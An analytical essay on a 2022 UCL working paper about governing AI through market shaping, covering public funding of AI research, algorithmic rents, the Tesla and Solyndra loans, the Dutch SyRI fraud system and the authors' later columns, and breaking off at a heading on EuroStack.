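# Mazzucato, Schaake, Krier and Entsminger on Governing AI in the Public Interest

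## The authors and the economic ideas they drew on

*Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest* is a working paper by Mariana Mazzucato, Marietje Schaake, Seb Krier and Josh Entsminger. The Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose (IIPP) at University College London (UCL) published it in July 2022. In the abstract, the four argue that governments racing for leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) should pay more attention to the direction of AI innovation, meaning the problems and uses people develop the technology for. They propose market shaping, in which governments use public investment, purchasing, rules and contracts to influence what markets produce, so that AI advances public interests.

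The economics is largely Mazzucato's, who set out an early version of it in the book *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013).

### The four authors

In 2022 Mazzucato was Professor in Economics of Innovation and Public Value at UCL and director of IIPP, which she founded in 2017. Entsminger also gave IIPP as his affiliation in *Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (2022), a paper of his own from the same month as the joint paper. An IIPP event notice, *PhD in Conversation*, lists him as a doctoral candidate with a thesis on DARPA, the US military's research agency.

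The other two came from technology policy. Schaake sat in the European Parliament for a Dutch liberal party from 2009 to 2019, then became international policy director at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center. She started that job in November 2019, according to *Marietje Schaake*, her entry in The Org's business directory. She was also president of the CyberPeace Institute until the end of 2021, and the institute lists her with the same Stanford title after she stepped down.

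Krier practised law, joined the UK Government's Office for Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and later became a senior technology policy researcher at the same Stanford centre before leaving for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Sebastien Krier (Seb)*, a profile from the AI safety research programme MATS, gives the order of these jobs but no date for the last move, so he may have been at Stanford or DeepMind when the paper came out in July 2022.

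### Market failure and market shaping

Under economists' standard test, a government should step into a market only when the market is failing, meaning that it allocates resources badly when left alone. Research is a common example. Suppose a project would cost a firm $10 million and bring it $8 million in sales, while other firms that learned from the result would gain another $7 million. Society would come out $5 million ahead, but the firm would lose $2 million, so it doesn't start the project. A subsidy of slightly more than $2 million would make the project profitable. Pollution is the reverse case. A factory that does not pay for the harm it does to its neighbours produces too much, and a tax equal to the harm corrects this.

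On this view, the government should make prices reflect the full costs and benefits, then leave firms to decide what to invent. Public choice theorists, who study the incentives of politicians and officials, think the government should do even less. They argue that officials can be corrupt and public spending can crowd out private business, so intervention may do more harm than the market failure it was meant to fix.

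In *The inclusive entrepreneurial state*, Mazzucato (2022) objects that this account understates what governments contribute, and that other groups therefore receive too much of the credit and income. US public agencies funded far more than basic research. The National Science Foundation funded the early science, DARPA funded applied work (including the beginnings of the internet), and the Small Business Innovation Research programme gave young companies early finance and government contracts. In biotechnology and nanotechnology, Mazzucato argues, private investors mostly invested once the returns were in sight.

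Mazzucato also gives an example from AI in *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it* (2026), an excerpt from her book *The Common Good Economy*. In the 1970s, a DARPA programme paid Carnegie Mellon University, MIT and the Stanford Research Institute to work on speech recognition, which led to systems that could handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words. DARPA kept funding language and learning technologies through the 1980s and 1990s, decades before companies sold voice assistants.

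A government that funds, buys and regulates on this scale influences the direction of innovation, whether or not it means to. If hospitals buy software that detects tumours and police forces buy facial recognition, developers will build more of both. Mazzucato's earlier paper *Building the Entrepreneurial State* therefore distinguishes the rate of innovation, which governments already try to raise, from its direction, which she wants them to choose openly.

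Entsminger applies the idea to governments' own use of AI. An office that automates its paperwork can use the same software to cut staff or to give existing staff more time with the public. The outcome depends on what the office is trying to achieve, and Entsminger expects administrators who care mainly about efficiency to get AI that serves efficiency. He regards better purchasing as only a first step, since laws and institutions also affect which AI products companies develop and which they drop.

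The gap between the two schools is narrower than Mazzucato's contrast suggests. A carbon tax is a textbook correction of a market failure, but it also steers inventors away from fossil fuels. The schools differ over who chooses the direction of innovation. A carbon tax puts a price on harm and lets firms decide how to respond, whether by switching to solar power or simply using less energy. Under market shaping, the government chooses a goal and backs it with money and contracts. This relies much more on officials' judgement, and much of the later criticism of Mazzucato concerns that reliance.

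### Horizontal policy and missions

Most innovation policy doesn't specify goals. A research tax credit open to any company in any industry is a typical horizontal policy, because it supports innovation in general and lets recipients choose the purpose of their research. In the 2022 abstract, Mazzucato and her co-authors describe national AI strategies as horizontal in this sense.

Mazzucato's alternative is the mission, a concrete public goal around which government organises investment and partnerships. Her model is the Apollo programme. Its goal of landing a person on the Moon and bringing them back was specific enough that anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, but it left the method open and gave companies in electronics, materials, nutrition and software problems to solve. A present-day equivalent would be making a city carbon neutral, which involves construction, transport, food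 and energy firms. The European Union has adopted the approach for part of its research budget, with mission areas in climate change, cancer, water, cities and soil.

Critics of industrial policy have long warned that governments are bad at "picking winners", or choosing which company or technology to back. Mazzucato answers that in a mission, the government picks a problem and supports whichever organisations are willing to work on it. She also wants the government to spread its money over many projects and expect some to fail. This only partly removes the difficulty, because officials still have to decide which willing organisations receive grants and when to stop funding a project that is not working.

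Some problems may suit a mission better than others. The economist Richard Nelson asked in 1977 why a country able to reach the Moon had not solved poverty. Mazzucato accepts his point that social problems involve politics and behaviour as well as technology, and for that reason calls the green transition more complex than the Moon landing. Many public uses of AI, such as those in schools or welfare offices, look more like the social problems Nelson described than like the Moon landing.

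### Economic, digital and algorithmic rents

A government that helps to create a market has an interest in who collects the income from it. Economists distinguish the profit a firm earns by making something better or cheaper from economic rent, the income it gets from controlling a scarce or protected position. For example, the owner of a field beside a new railway station can charge more for it without having built anything. A company collects digital rents when it controls a platform, a body of data or a network of users that others cannot easily do without, and charges them for access.

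Algorithmic rent, a narrower idea, is income that a firm captures through the design of its algorithms without improving the service. For example, a shopping site might rank kettles by price and customer rating, with a good $30 kettle at the top. If the site then starts selling the top position, the maker of a slightly worse $32 kettle might agree to pay $4 per sale for it and raise the price to $36. Shoppers who trust the ranking now pay $6 more than before for a worse kettle, and the site keeps $4 of that. Soon the maker of the $30 kettle also has to pay to regain the position it used to hold for free.

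Real cases are harder to classify, because a paid listing can introduce shoppers to a good new product and the site has costs to cover. A regulator would need to know how the ranking worked before and after the change. The distinction still matters for policy, because a government can tax or limit a pure rent without losing anything useful, while doing the same to ordinary profit may discourage investment. Mazzucato and various colleagues published articles on the subject after the 2022 working paper, including *Mapping modern economic rents* (2023) and *Amazon's algorithmic rents* (2024).

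### Risk and reward: Tesla and Solyndra

Mazzucato objects that taxpayers carry the risk of public investment while private owners keep the reward. She has illustrated this more than once with two loans from the US Department of Energy. In the 2026 excerpt she describes them as nearly identical loan guarantees issued in 2009, of $465 million to the carmaker Tesla and $500 million to the solar panel maker Solyndra. Solyndra went bankrupt two years later and the public bore the cost. Tesla succeeded, but the government gained nothing from its success because, Mazzucato writes, the contract entitled the government to three million Tesla shares only if the company failed.

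Official documents support the general story, though several details differ. Solyndra's guarantee was for $535 million. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, in *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015), found that the department had paid out over $500 million and put the loss to taxpayers at more than $500 million. Tesla's money was a direct loan, which the Department of Energy's *Tesla* page dates to January 2010. According to Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2013), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, the company cleared the debt on May 22, 2013 by paying $451.8 million, including a $10.8 million charge for paying early, so the government recovered its money with interest.

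The excerpt is least accurate about the shares. The government held a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, for 3,090,111 Tesla shares at $7.54 each. The warrant would have become more valuable the better Tesla did, but it expired when Tesla repaid the loan. Quartz's *Tesla's loan payback deprives US of stock options worth $270 million* adds that the government could not have used the warrant before 2018, and that in March 2013 it agreed to give it up if Tesla paid early. Mazzucato is wrong about the instrument but about right about the effect, since Tesla did well enough to repay early and so ended the public's claim on its success.

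Tesla's shares stood at $87.24 on the day it repaid its loan, according to Autoblog's *Tesla pays back $465M DOE loan* (2013). If the government had bought shares at $7.54 and sold them at that day's price, it would have made $79.70 a share, or about $246 million in total. Quartz put the forgone gain at $248 million. Mazzucato would have preferred a contract that gave the government three million shares outright upon success, which would have been worth $262 million at the same price.

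The table sets these sums against a Solyndra loss of $500 million, which is slightly too low.

| Terms of the Tesla loan | Value of the public stake | Solyndra loss after the stake |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant expires on repayment (what happened) | $0 | $500 million |
| Warrant survives repayment, shares at $87.24 | $246 million | $254 million |
| Three million free shares on repayment, at $87.24 | $262 million | $238 million |
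| Three million free shares, at $258 | $774 million | None, with $274 million left over |

The last row uses the lowest Tesla share price that Mazzucato gives for 2013, when she has the shares trading between $258 and $479. That range is too high for the spring of 2013. Tesla started the year at $33.87 and sold new shares in May for about $92. Mazzucato had earlier put the 2013 price at $90, which does fit. At the true price, a stake in Tesla would have covered around half of the Solyndra loss, whereas the excerpt implies that it would have covered all of it. The shares had to reach about $169 for the warrant to make up $500 million. They later did, so a government that had kept the warrant could have gained more than it lost on Solyndra, at the risk of ending up with nothing if Tesla had done badly.

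Different terms might also have changed how the companies behaved. Repaying early freed Tesla from limits on its capital spending and from a rule about how much stock its chief executive, Elon Musk, had to own. A warrant that lasted beyond the loan would have given Tesla less reason to repay early, and the company might have asked for a lower interest rate in exchange. A share clause in Tesla's contract would not have fixed the problems with the Solyndra loan. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that Solyndra had given the department inaccurate and misleading information, and that officials missed chances to notice. Part of the loss came from weak checking, which is a matter of state capacity (the skills, staff and institutions a government needs to carry out its policies).

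Two loans, one a famous success and the other a famous failure, are a small sample. They show how a public investor can give away the gains in a contract. Only the results of a whole portfolio could show whether public investors as a group would cover their losses by taking shares.

### Conditions on public money

Mazzucato thinks the government should have a claim on the proceeds when it funds a particular company or product, but that education and basic research need not pay the Treasury back. Some economists would say that the government needs no shares, because it already earns a return through taxes, jobs and the spread of knowledge. She replies that companies can shift profits and work to other countries, and that patents on early-stage research slow the spread of knowledge.

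Shares are one way to make that claim. Conditionality is broader and covers any requirement attached to public money or contracts, such as profit sharing, access or transparency. NASA put a "no excess profits" clause into its Apollo contracts. AT&T kept its US telephone monopoly on condition that it reinvested part of its profits in research, which led to Bell Labs. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Austria tied its support for airlines to environmental targets.

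The largest recent case in the 2026 excerpt is the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which offered about $53 billion in incentives for making semiconductors. Mazzucato reports that companies could not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks. Those with projects above $150 million had to share profits above a set threshold with the government and present childcare plans for their workers. She thinks the Act should have gone further and required seats for workers on company boards. She concedes that too many conditions can stifle entrepreneurship, but doesn't say how many is too many.

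## What the July 2022 paper argued about AI and the state

This account of the joint paper is based on its abstract and the opening passage that Stanford's Cyber Policy Center published, which give the argument but not the individual recommendations. Entsminger's own paper from the same month gives more detail on how governments buy and use AI, and the views in it are his alone.

### Public money and private gains

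*Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest* opens by arguing that the US government played a leading role in funding AI research and invested in the infrastructure that brought the results to market. Its early spending on computing capacity laid the groundwork for the powerful AI tools of 2022. Large technology companies still benefit from this public investment, which started in the 1950s and continues today. The paper then discusses the harm these tools could do as more people and organisations adopt them. It argues that some problems have already appeared, and that the unregulated expansion of AI may worsen economic inequality and violate human rights.

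The history is well supported for computing in general. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of US government support for computing research, found that the federal government funded most of the country's early digital computers. Federal agencies also provided the vast majority of funding for university computing research.

AI itself relied more on private support at the start. In 1950 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wrote two papers on programming a computer to play chess, and later brought the young researchers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky to work with him there. The 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field received $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation, and companies paid their own staff to attend. One of the four organisers came from IBM, but the company's interest then declined, and an internal report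 from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI.

Public money soon became the main source of funding. The US Air Force paid for almost all of the work on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic and which many regard as the first successful AI program. In 1962 DARPA opened an office for information processing, and according to the National Research Council the agency provided most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. One DARPA project at MIT, intended mainly to let many people share a computer, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI research that had few specific objectives. Companies later took out most of the patents. IBM alone received 297 AI-related US patents between 1976 and 1997.

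The Council's history ends before the current generation of AI, which depends much more on private spending. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government* (2025) describes a field in which a few large companies drive research. Nvidia has about 80% of the AI chip market, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the few providers that control over two-thirds of a $600 billion cloud market. The paper argues for more federal funding of basic research, so playing down the public contribution would weaken its case. Technology companies did build on public research, but the larger their share of recent spending, the harder it is to say how much of their income they owe to that research.

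### The remedy

Mazzucato and her co-authors propose market shaping at home and a bolder technology policy agenda abroad. The international agenda would influence how governments, companies and other organisations deal with one another as they develop AI and spread its use. According to a catalogue description of *Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest*, the policies should serve "a sustainable, equitable and green digital economy". The authors call their recommendations limited and offer them to help policymakers frame a market-shaping approach.

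The international part of the argument addresses a difficulty with the domestic part. If a country attaches strict conditions to its AI funding, companies may move the work elsewhere, and a government that thinks it is in a race will hesitate to impose them. If several large governments set similar conditions, companies have less to gain from moving. Such an agreement is hard to reach because each government would like the others to go first.

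### From public funding to public direction

The opening passage claims that companies profit from research the public paid for, which may justify giving the public a share of the returns. It also claims that governments should influence what AI is developed for. The history of public funding supports the first claim much better than the second.

Mazzucato also makes the case for giving taxpayers a share of the rewards in *Socializing the risks and rewards of public investments* (2020), written with Andrea Laplane, an innovation researcher at the University of Sussex. Laplane and Mazzucato ask only whether the usual division of rewards takes account of the risks the state already bears, and say they are not arguing for a more active state.

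Laplane and Mazzucato also distinguish profit sharing from conditions on prices, access to knowledge and reinvestment, which are meant to ensure that society benefits directly from an innovation. Their example of a price condition is the US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. It allows an agency that supported an invention to license it to another company if the patent holder does not take steps to put it to practical use. Some scholars read this as a requirement to sell publicly funded drugs at reasonable prices, but Laplane and Mazzucato note that the government had not applied the rule.

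Even the claim to a share is hard to quantify. Laplane and Mazzucato accept that public and private contributions are closely intertwined. For example, Bell Laboratories, the Rockefeller Foundation, IBM and the Air Force all funded parts of early AI within about ten years, and there is no agreed way to divide the credit.

A government's claim to set the direction of a technology needs a different justification from its claim to a share of the profit. Suppose a government pays $3 million of the $10 million it costs to develop software that reads medical scans. It has a reasonable case for 30% of the profit, but it needs a reason other than its contribution to think that software for scans is a better use of the money than software for advertising.

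The funding argument also leaves out most governments. The abstract addresses national and global administrations in general, but the public investment described in the opening passage is American. Entsminger notes that the UK has also invested in AI since the 1950s. Most countries contributed little or nothing to that early work, so they would have no right to steer AI if that right came from having funded it.

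The early funders also did not steer AI towards the public interest in the 2022 paper's sense. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of DARPA's information processing office, justified AI research as a key to military command-and-control systems. For the first 10 to 15 years, researchers could regard their work as largely free of immediate applications. DARPA later moved towards applied research with military uses.

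To get from public funding to public direction, the authors need at least four further premises:

- Governments can change what developers build.
- Markets left alone build the wrong things, or too much of them.
- Steering innovation works better than other remedies, such as banning a harmful use or compensating the people who lose out.
- Governments can choose a better direction and carry it out.

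The history offers some evidence that governments can change what developers build. DARPA's turn to military applications changed the work of the laboratories that depended on it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) argues more generally that public funding and purchasing often shape a technology long before it is commercially viable. Governments probably have less influence over a company that already has its own customers and capital, as the largest AI companies now do.

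The opening passage's only support for the idea that markets choose badly is a warning that AI may worsen inequality and violate rights. The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a fuller argument. Companies choose between inventions by expected profit, which can differ from the value to society. Suppose one invention would earn $12 million but impose $6 million of costs on other people, while another would earn $10 million and harm nobody. A company that can develop only one will choose the first, although society would be $4 million better off with the second. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, builds a model of such choices and combines it with data from several studies. He finds suggestive evidence of substantial distortions in industrial automation, health care and energy, and thinks correcting them could bring sizable benefits.

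This is good support for the view that innovation can go in the wrong direction, but it does not show how best to correct it. In the example, a $6 million tax would make the company switch even without a mission, a purchasing programme or a public stake.

Whether steering works better than the alternatives depends on the harm. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, study how to guide innovation to create better-paid jobs. In their model, steering is worth more in countries with less efficient social safety nets, where compensating workers afterwards is costly. As technology reduces the value of labour, the benefits of steering rise up to a point and then fall, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. A country with an efficient welfare system might therefore do better to let companies automate and then share out the gains. Redistribution is a poor remedy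 for human rights violations, for which a government is more likely to need a prohibition or a right of appeal.

Korinek and Stiglitz make their case without relying on who paid for the original research, and *Governing AI in the Public Interest* could do the same. If AI is doing serious harm that steering would prevent, a government that never funded AI research has as good a reason to act as the United States does. The public funding of the 1950s and 1960s is mainly useful for answering people who think governments have nothing to contribute to innovation.

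In the abstract, Mazzucato, Schaake, Krier and Entsminger largely assume that governments can choose well and carry out their choice. Entsminger examines this assumption in his own paper, and his findings are less encouraging.

### Lost skills and outsourcing

Entsminger focuses on AI inside government, where its use was growing quickly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre listed 143 AI systems in the EU public sector in an earlier database and 680 by 2022, though some of the increase may reflect better counting. Most of the administrations running these systems follow some version of new public management, which has dominated public administration in the United States and Europe since the 1990s. This approach gives the state a limited role and puts efficiency first.

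Entsminger worries that AI will start a spiral in such a setting. A public body that loses skills does worse work, and the public notices. The body then loses legitimacy, meaning people no longer accept it as the right organisation for the job. This makes it easier for politicians to outsource more of its work, and it loses its remaining skills.

Suppose a city's benefits office buys software to handle simple claims and lets its most experienced caseworkers go. Two years later the rules change and the software starts rejecting valid claims. Nobody left in the office can tell whether the supplier's fix is correct, so the city hires a consultancy to check it. After newspapers report complaints, the council decides the office is failing and contracts out the difficult claims too.

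Automation makes the problem worse because the office has fewer skilled people while it needs more technical skill to supervise the systems that replaced them. Entsminger calls this a possible way of "privatising by other means". He asks the EU to review existing AI systems at every level, from its own institutions down to cities. The review would look for automation that is eroding public skills or moving public work into private hands, and for consultancies that are changing how an agency deals with citizens.

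He describes a plausible mechanism but gives no figures on how often it occurs. An office could also use the time it saves to train its staff, which would reverse the spiral. One safeguard is a long-term commitment to a particular system, which would protect it from changes of government, but Entsminger warns that this could also tie the government to one supplier.

The spiral matters for market shaping because the policy needs officials with the skill to write conditions that companies cannot easily evade and then check compliance. Laplane and Mazzucato similarly argue that governments should choose public investment instruments their agencies can manage, since grants are open to abuse and rent seeking, while public venture capital requires a lot of monitoring.

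### Public purchasing and rents

A large public contract can pay for a product's early development, and the contract's terms can influence the features that private customers later receive. Entsminger adds that governments affect the market by deciding who gets access to public data and computing power.

He is concerned that this money and access may go to companies that live off digital and algorithmic rents. A government can end up supporting such a company even when the product it buys is a good one. Entsminger therefore proposes a review of whether procurement, advisory contracts and grants subsidise the extraction of rents, starting with three concerns:

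- **Who wins the contracts.** Purchasing rules may favour large companies that know how to deal with them, and so strengthen firms that already dominate the market.
- **What the contracts require.** Conditions on public contracts may or may not bring early development into line with long-term public value.
- **What else the supplier does.** A public contract may help a company whose other products cause harm, for example by violating privacy.

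The last concern goes well beyond ordinary purchasing practice. A police force that buys good translation software at a fair price would normally have no reason to ask about the supplier's other business. Under Entsminger's review, it would matter if the company also sold people's location data. He draws on the public administration scholar Barry Bozeman, who uses "public value failure" for cases where a society's means of creating public value break down, even if the market works efficiently. A market in kidneys might match buyers and sellers well and still be a failure in this sense, because it changes who gets access to a life-saving organ. Entsminger suggests that markets for health and location data may be failures of the same kind, and that paying people for their data would not fix them.

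The first two concerns can conflict. Every extra condition adds paperwork, which a large company can give to its legal department but a small one may not be able to afford. A government that wants both more conditions and more small suppliers would have to keep the conditions few and simple, or help small companies meet them. Entsminger also offers no test for telling rent from ordinary profit, which reviewers would need to judge any particular contract.

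In his sixth and last recommendation, he suggests that the EU consider a European AI commons as a way to depend less on suppliers. This would be a shared collection of the best available algorithms for tasks in which everyone gains more from sharing than from competing. His example is energy efficiency, since deep learning uses a lot of electricity. The idea resembles the public AI infrastructure that several people later proposed, but is more modest.

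### The SyRI case

Entsminger's main example of harmful public AI is SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication), which the Dutch government used to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Legislation authorized its use from January 2014.

Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, could ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI, usually on a particular neighbourhood. A separate organisation replaced people's names with codes and linked their records, which could come from 17 broad categories including work, tax, property and housing. A risk model then gave points for each warning sign. If the total passed a cut-off, analysts at a government inspectorate checked the case for errors and could send a risk report to the bodies that had asked for the search. A warning sign such as low water use might mean that someone who claimed benefits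 as a single person was living with a partner elsewhere, but AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) points out that it might also mean a frugal household or a broken meter.

The government did not have to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them. A coalition of civil society groups sued in 2018, and The Hague District Court (2020) ruled on 5 February 2020 that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life.

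The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the problem was serious enough to justify some intrusion. They objected to the secrecy and the weak safeguards. The government described the model as a "simple decision tree" but refused to disclose it, saying people could adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore couldn't check the description, and people with a risk report had no good way to contest the report. No independent body reviewed projects in advance to check whether they needed so much data.

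The government confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court saw a risk that the system would make biased links, for example to low income or an immigrant background, and could not tell whether the safeguards addressed that risk. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated, and it did not rule out risk profiling in general.

SyRI also achieved very little. AlgorithmWatch reports that municipalities requested five projects in SyRI's first five years and that only two went ahead. According to an investigation by the newspaper *De Volkskrant*, neither project detected new fraud.

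The SyRI case fits poorly with the joint paper's diagnosis, which blames the unregulated expansion of AI. Public bodies ran SyRI for a purpose the court accepted, and the problem was the law written specifically for it. An earlier Dutch project, Waterproof, compared water use with the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised it. Maranke Wieringa, a researcher at Utrecht University, told AlgorithmWatch that the government later got around the legal objection by passing the legislation that created SyRI.

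### The assumption of a benevolent state

Entsminger admits that the public value theory he relies on tends to presume a benevolent state and institutions that stop it from abusing its power. He calls this presumption highly contested among public value theorists and in public choice theory. The Dutch courts did provide such a check, but only six years after the law took effect and only because private groups brought a case.

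A later government can put an AI system to another use, even if the system was built with good intentions. Entsminger imagines software that judges how tanned people look in their holiday photos, which someone could adapt for racial profiling. By the same reasoning, the data and computing power that a government builds up for a worthwhile mission will also be available to the next government.

Even a government with good intentions would have to decide what the public interest is. Entsminger adapts a list of 15 values from European AI strategies and marks only three as matters of consensus: freedom, responsibility, and justice and fairness. The 12 he marks as disputed include privacy, equality, democracy and sustainability. Equality and sustainability are close to the aims in the joint paper's catalogue description. Entsminger does not think experts should settle such disputes on the public's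 behalf. He concludes that the purposes of AI should remain a matter of political argument, and that no use of AI in government is merely technical.

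## How the authors developed the argument from late 2022 to 2026

Mazzucato did most of the later writing on the joint paper's themes, in newspaper columns with new co-authors, a working paper on industrial strategy and her 2026 book, *The Common Good Economy*. In 2022 she called for a mission for AI itself. By 2026 she mostly treated AI as one part of missions in areas such as health and climate, and wanted the public to own some of the infrastructure and data behind it. Schaake and Krier wrote about AI policy separately, and Krier explored a much more market-based approach.

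### Acting before the harm

In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, *AI in the Common Interest*, by Gabriela Ramos and Mazzucato, called for an end to light-touch self-regulation. Ramos was then an assistant director-general at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's 193 member states had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics a year earlier.

The main addition to the July paper is an argument about timing. When governments leave markets alone, taxpayers end up paying for the rescue, as they did after the 2008 financial crisis and during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ramos and Mazzucato warn that a late rescue may not work with AI, because developers are often surprised by how powerful their own systems are.

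This gives every government a reason to act early, whether or not it funded the original research. But it is a stronger reason for early testing and limits on use than for steering. If a system's developers cannot predict what it will do, a ministry will struggle to pick the best use for it five years ahead.

Ramos and Mazzucato want governments to attach conditions to public funding and to be able to build sensitive systems without relying on private suppliers. They also propose an "ethical by design" AI mission. Unlike the Moon landing, this mission has no clear end point, so a government's claim to have completed it would be hard to disprove.

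### Regulation, design and the GPS example

In an April 2024 column for Project Syndicate, Mazzucato and the economist Fausto Gernone approved of the EU's AI Act and expected its basic principles to last, even though ChatGPT had forced regulators to rewrite parts of the draft. But they argued that governments that only regulate have little influence over how a technology is designed, and that the design largely determines who can use it and who profits.

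They illustrate this with the internet. DARPA helped coordinate its early design, which followed the "end-to-end" principle. The network just delivers data, and anyone can build a new service at the edges without asking permission. They contrast it with the US telephone system, where the government mostly regulated a private monopoly. In 1955 AT&T persuaded the Federal Communications Commission to ban a device that reduced noise on telephone receivers.

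Mazzucato and Gernone don't mention that a federal appeals court overturned the decision in 1956, or that the commission itself opened the network to other companies' equipment in 1968. Regulation did eventually open the telephone system, but it took 13 years, so the case supports their point about speed more than their point about the limits of regulation.

Their other example is GPS. The US Department of Defense built it to coordinate military forces and deliberately made the public signal less accurate. Once civilian use overtook military use, the Clinton administration made the system more responsive to civilian and commercial users around the world. Companies then built navigation, logistics and location services on it. Mazzucato and Gernone conclude that governing a technology for the common good is a conscious choice that requires continued investment and the capacity to deliver.

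The example applies only partly to AI. The US government owned the satellites, so it could decide on its own to improve the public signal. Private companies own most of the leading AI models, so a government that wants to open them up has to regulate, pay for access or build its own.

The costs also differ, because a satellite broadcasts the same signal however many receivers pick it up, while every answer from an AI model uses computing power. If a public AI service spent one cent on each answer and 10 million people each asked it 20 questions a day, it would cost $2 million a day, or $730 million a year. The government would have to pay that or ration the service.

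Security is also harder to manage with AI than with GPS. The US military could offer civilians a better GPS signal and keep separate signals for itself, but a government that publishes a powerful AI model for anyone to download cannot take it back if criminals find a use for it.

In the GPS decision, the government removed a restriction and left companies to find uses for the signal. It did not choose a direction for innovation, so the decision was closer to horizontal policy than to a mission. GPS is therefore a good argument for public infrastructure that anyone can use. Public datasets, such as weather records or anonymised medical scans, are a closer match to GPS than AI models are, because a government often owns them already and can share them cheaply.

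Mazzucato and Gernone also extend the idea of algorithmic rents to generative AI. Developers train models on copyrighted text, music and images, and then keep users inside their own services, so less money reaches the artists. In the column, they propose attaching conditions to public funding, including profit sharing, transparency and high labour and environmental standards. They say these conditions would not conflict with a competitive AI industry, but offer no evidence about how AI companies respond to them.

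### Digital feudalism

Project Syndicate published two more of Mazzucato's columns in February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The first revived the term "digital feudalism", which she had used in a 2019 column for Social Europe that already argued the danger of AI lay in its direction, not its pace. The term compares the big platforms to medieval lords, who lived off peasants' need for land. In this comparison, access to users, data and computing power takes the place of land.

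In *Resisting digital feudalism* (PubAffairs Bruxelles), Mazzucato applies the comparison to cloud computing. Even if a model cost nothing to build, its owner would usually have to pay Amazon, Microsoft or Google for somewhere to run it. She also fears that AI companies will copy the platforms and start charging for things people cannot easily do without, such as privacy, online safety, freedom from advertising and a basic listing for a small business.

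Mazzucato draws on IIPP's research into algorithmic rents, which the Omidyar Foundation funded, according to *Digital*, a page on her website. That research covered established platforms such as Google and Facebook, and AI companies won't necessarily behave the same way. A chatbot that steered people towards bad products would lose customers if they could easily switch to another. Mazzucato's warning is therefore strongest where switching is hard, for example when a hospital has built its records system around one supplier.

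Mazzucato argues in her column that the real question is how to shape markets, not whether to regulate. Yet her most specific proposal is a regulation requiring platforms to disclose how their algorithms allocate users' attention. Regulators would add this to companies' standard reports, much as they do with climate information. AI developers would also face pressure to reveal their training data, their safeguards and the harm their products cause. Economists who think only market failure justifies intervention could support much of this, since customers can't judge what they are buying if they don't know how a ranking works.

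In the column, Mazzucato also considered whether DeepSeek could weaken the cloud companies' dominance. The Chinese company had just released a model that appeared to match its rivals' models with much less computing power. She thought it was too early to tell. Cheaper models help small companies, but lower prices may lead people to use AI far more, so total demand for cloud computing could still rise.

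### The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan

Four days later Mazzucato and Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, criticised the British government's new AI plan, which Prime Minister Keir Starmer had published in January 2025. The plan aimed to increase publicly controlled computing power twentyfold by 2030 and to automate tasks in public services, and it came with £14 billion in commitments from technology companies.

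In *Governing AI for the public interest* (Arab News), Mazzucato and Valletti object that the plan spends public money on initiatives without clear goals or conditions. They think the government should stop treating AI as a sector that deserves more or less support and treat it as a general-purpose technology, one that changes many industries at once, as electricity did. On that view, a minister should start with what hospitals, schools and power companies need, then work out where AI can help. Mazzucato later told Andor (2026), in *Economics on the left side*, that any mission in health or sustainability would increasingly include AI.

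Mazzucato and Valletti also stress how uncertain the benefits are. They cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.07% a year over ten years, and Philippe Aghion's of 1.3% a year. In an economy of £3 trillion, about the size of the UK's, Acemoglu's rate would add roughly £21 billion to annual output after a decade, and Aghion's more than £410 billion. They also cite an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues of a one-off gain of up to 14%, but that figure appears to come from a study of customer-support workers at one company and is not comparable with the other two. All three estimates predate the much more capable AI systems of 2026.

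Uncertainty on this scale strengthens the case for profit sharing, because a company would owe the government nothing if its product disappointed, but the public would gain if it was a great success. Profit sharing does less to address the authors' other worry, that growth fails to appear and the country is left with more debt and with foreign companies running crucial infrastructure.

Conditions would also not apply to all of the money, because the £14 billion is private. The government can only set terms on what it offers in return, such as land, electricity connections and contracts.

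The column's own proposals are:

- mandatory audits that reveal how AI systems make money from users' attention
- public funding that gives priority to small and British companies over large foreign ones
- a windfall tax on AI platforms, which profit from data on the open internet, to pay for open-source AI and public innovation
- public AI infrastructure, covering everything from chips and connectivity to software.

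Several of these policies are for the AI sector, despite the authors' advice not to treat AI as a sector. Support for British companies is the clearest case. It might reduce Britain's dependence on American suppliers, but a British monopoly could collect rents from the public too. Darling (2026) reports in *Who owns the future?* that over a third of the firms supported by the government's main AI fund have American owners, based on freedom of information disclosures. That would trouble Mazzucato and Valletti, though a company's nationality is only a rough guide to where its jobs and profits go.

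The windfall tax would raise little from AI developers that are losing money, because it is a tax on profits. Mazzucato and Valletti also suggest that the government consider proposals to undo Google's purchase of DeepMind, the London laboratory where Krier now works. Google bought it in 2014 and has since merged it with another of its AI teams, so there is no longer a separate company to take back.

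### EuroStack

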